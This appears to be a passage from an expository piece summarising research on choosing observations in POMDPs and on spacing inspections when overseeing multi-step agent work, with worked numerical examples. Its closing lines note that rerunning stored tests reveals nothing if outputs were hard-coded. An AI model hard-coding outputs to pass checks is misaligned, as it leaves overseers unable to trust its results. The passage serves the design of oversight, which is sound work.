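Designers often have to decide which observations to collect before any work starts. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) call this the optimal observability problem. The designers know the process but can give the agent only a limited number of distinct observations. They want to know whether they can assign observations to states so that the agent's expected cost stays below a given limit.

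The choice of observations can matter more than their number. In one of their examples, an agent starts at random in one of four positions on a line, two on each side of a goal, and can step left or right. The table compares two views with only two observations each. It assumes that every step succeeds and that a step off the end leaves the agent in place.

| What the agent sees | How it acts | Average steps to the goal |
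|---|---|---|
| Its exact position | Steps toward the goal | 1.5 |
| Which side of the goal it is on | Steps toward the goal | 1.5 |
| How far away the goal is | Remembers its moves | 2.25 |
| How far away the goal is | Tosses a coin at each step | 5 |

An agent that knows which side of the goal it is on can act as well as one that knows its exact position, because the same move is best everywhere on that side. If the agent sees only its distance from the goal, it cannot tell apart positions that need opposite moves, so without memory or randomness it never reaches the goal from some positions.

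Konsta and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. There are only finitely many ways to assign a limited number of observations to a finite number of states, but no algorithm can always determine whether a given assignment allows a strategy that keeps the expected cost below the limit. This is because an agent with unlimited memory can base its actions on arbitrarily long histories.

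The problem becomes solvable if the agent has no memory. If the agent must also act without randomness, the problem is NP-complete, meaning a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may need a very long time to find one. If the agent can act randomly, an algorithm can still solve the problem with a reasonable amount of computer memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. The same approach covers sensors that designers can switch on or off, where each sensor reveals one exact position.

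For agents with neither memory nor randomness, the smallest number of observations needed for optimal performance equals the smallest number of different actions that an optimal strategy can use, because all states with the same action can share an observation. A computer can find this number by testing every subset of the actions, which is easy for three actions but means testing about a million subsets for twenty.

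By this rule the reviewer needs at least three observations, one each for merging, rejecting and rerunning. Grading the agent's actions takes four, because no two of the four situations have the same set of acceptable actions.

### How far apart inspections can be

When an agent works through a long series of steps, the overseer must also decide how often to inspect the work. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) studies processes in which the overseer can see every step but not whether it was correct. The overseer gets a verdict only at the end or at an inspection, and tries to learn from many runs which steps cause failures.

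The effect of an early mistake on the final result fades because later steps can repair bad work or spoil good work. Suppose each step leaves the work in a good or bad state, and every later step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other state. Each step then preserves 81% of the statistical difference between a good and a bad start, so about 12% remains after ten steps.

Let η be the largest share of this difference that can survive one step, and let Δ² measure how much a correct and an incorrect step differ at first. If the next inspection is k steps away, distinguishing them takes at least

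n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k Δ²)

runs, where ε is the sum of the two error rates, for missing a faulty step and for blaming a correct one. The number of runs therefore grows exponentially with the distance to the next inspection. Emadi calls the greatest distance that n runs can cover the critical horizon, which is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η).

Emadi applies this to a 50-stage process for making computer chips, with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. The critical horizon is about 47 stages, so a final test alone is not enough. For ε = 0.1, an inspection at the midpoint reduces the minimum number of wafers from about 13,700 to about 236. If η is 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages and the formula no longer requires an intermediate inspection. With η = 0.85 but only 100 wafers, the horizon shrinks to about 18 stages and the process needs at least two intermediate inspections.

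If every step loses information at the same rate, spacing the inspections evenly is best for the worst-placed step. With m inspections in a process of H steps, the longest gap is then H/(m + 1), rounded up. If the rates differ, Emadi gives each step a weight of ln(1/η) and limits the total weight in each gap to about ln(nΔ²). Placing each inspection as late as this limit allows uses the fewest inspections.

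For example, suppose η is 0.95 for the first 25 stages and 0.7 for the last 25, with 10,000 wafers and Δ² = 0.2 as before. The budget is about 7.6. An inspection at the midpoint leaves the last 25 stages with a total cost of 8.9, which is over budget. The rule instead places the inspection after stage 42, where a single inspection keeps both gaps within budget.

Running the process many times from the same starting point doesn't replace inspections. The runs often share mistakes. If the correlation between their results is 0.2, 500 runs reduce random error only as much as 5 independent runs would. Even if the runs are independent, doubling their number extends the horizon by only about 6.6 steps at η = 0.9.

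The formula sets a minimum, so a schedule that meets it may still be inadequate if the process loses information faster than η suggests. It also assumes that an inspection provides some information about whether the work so far is correct. Rerunning the stored tests would not provide that information if the outputs were hard-coded.
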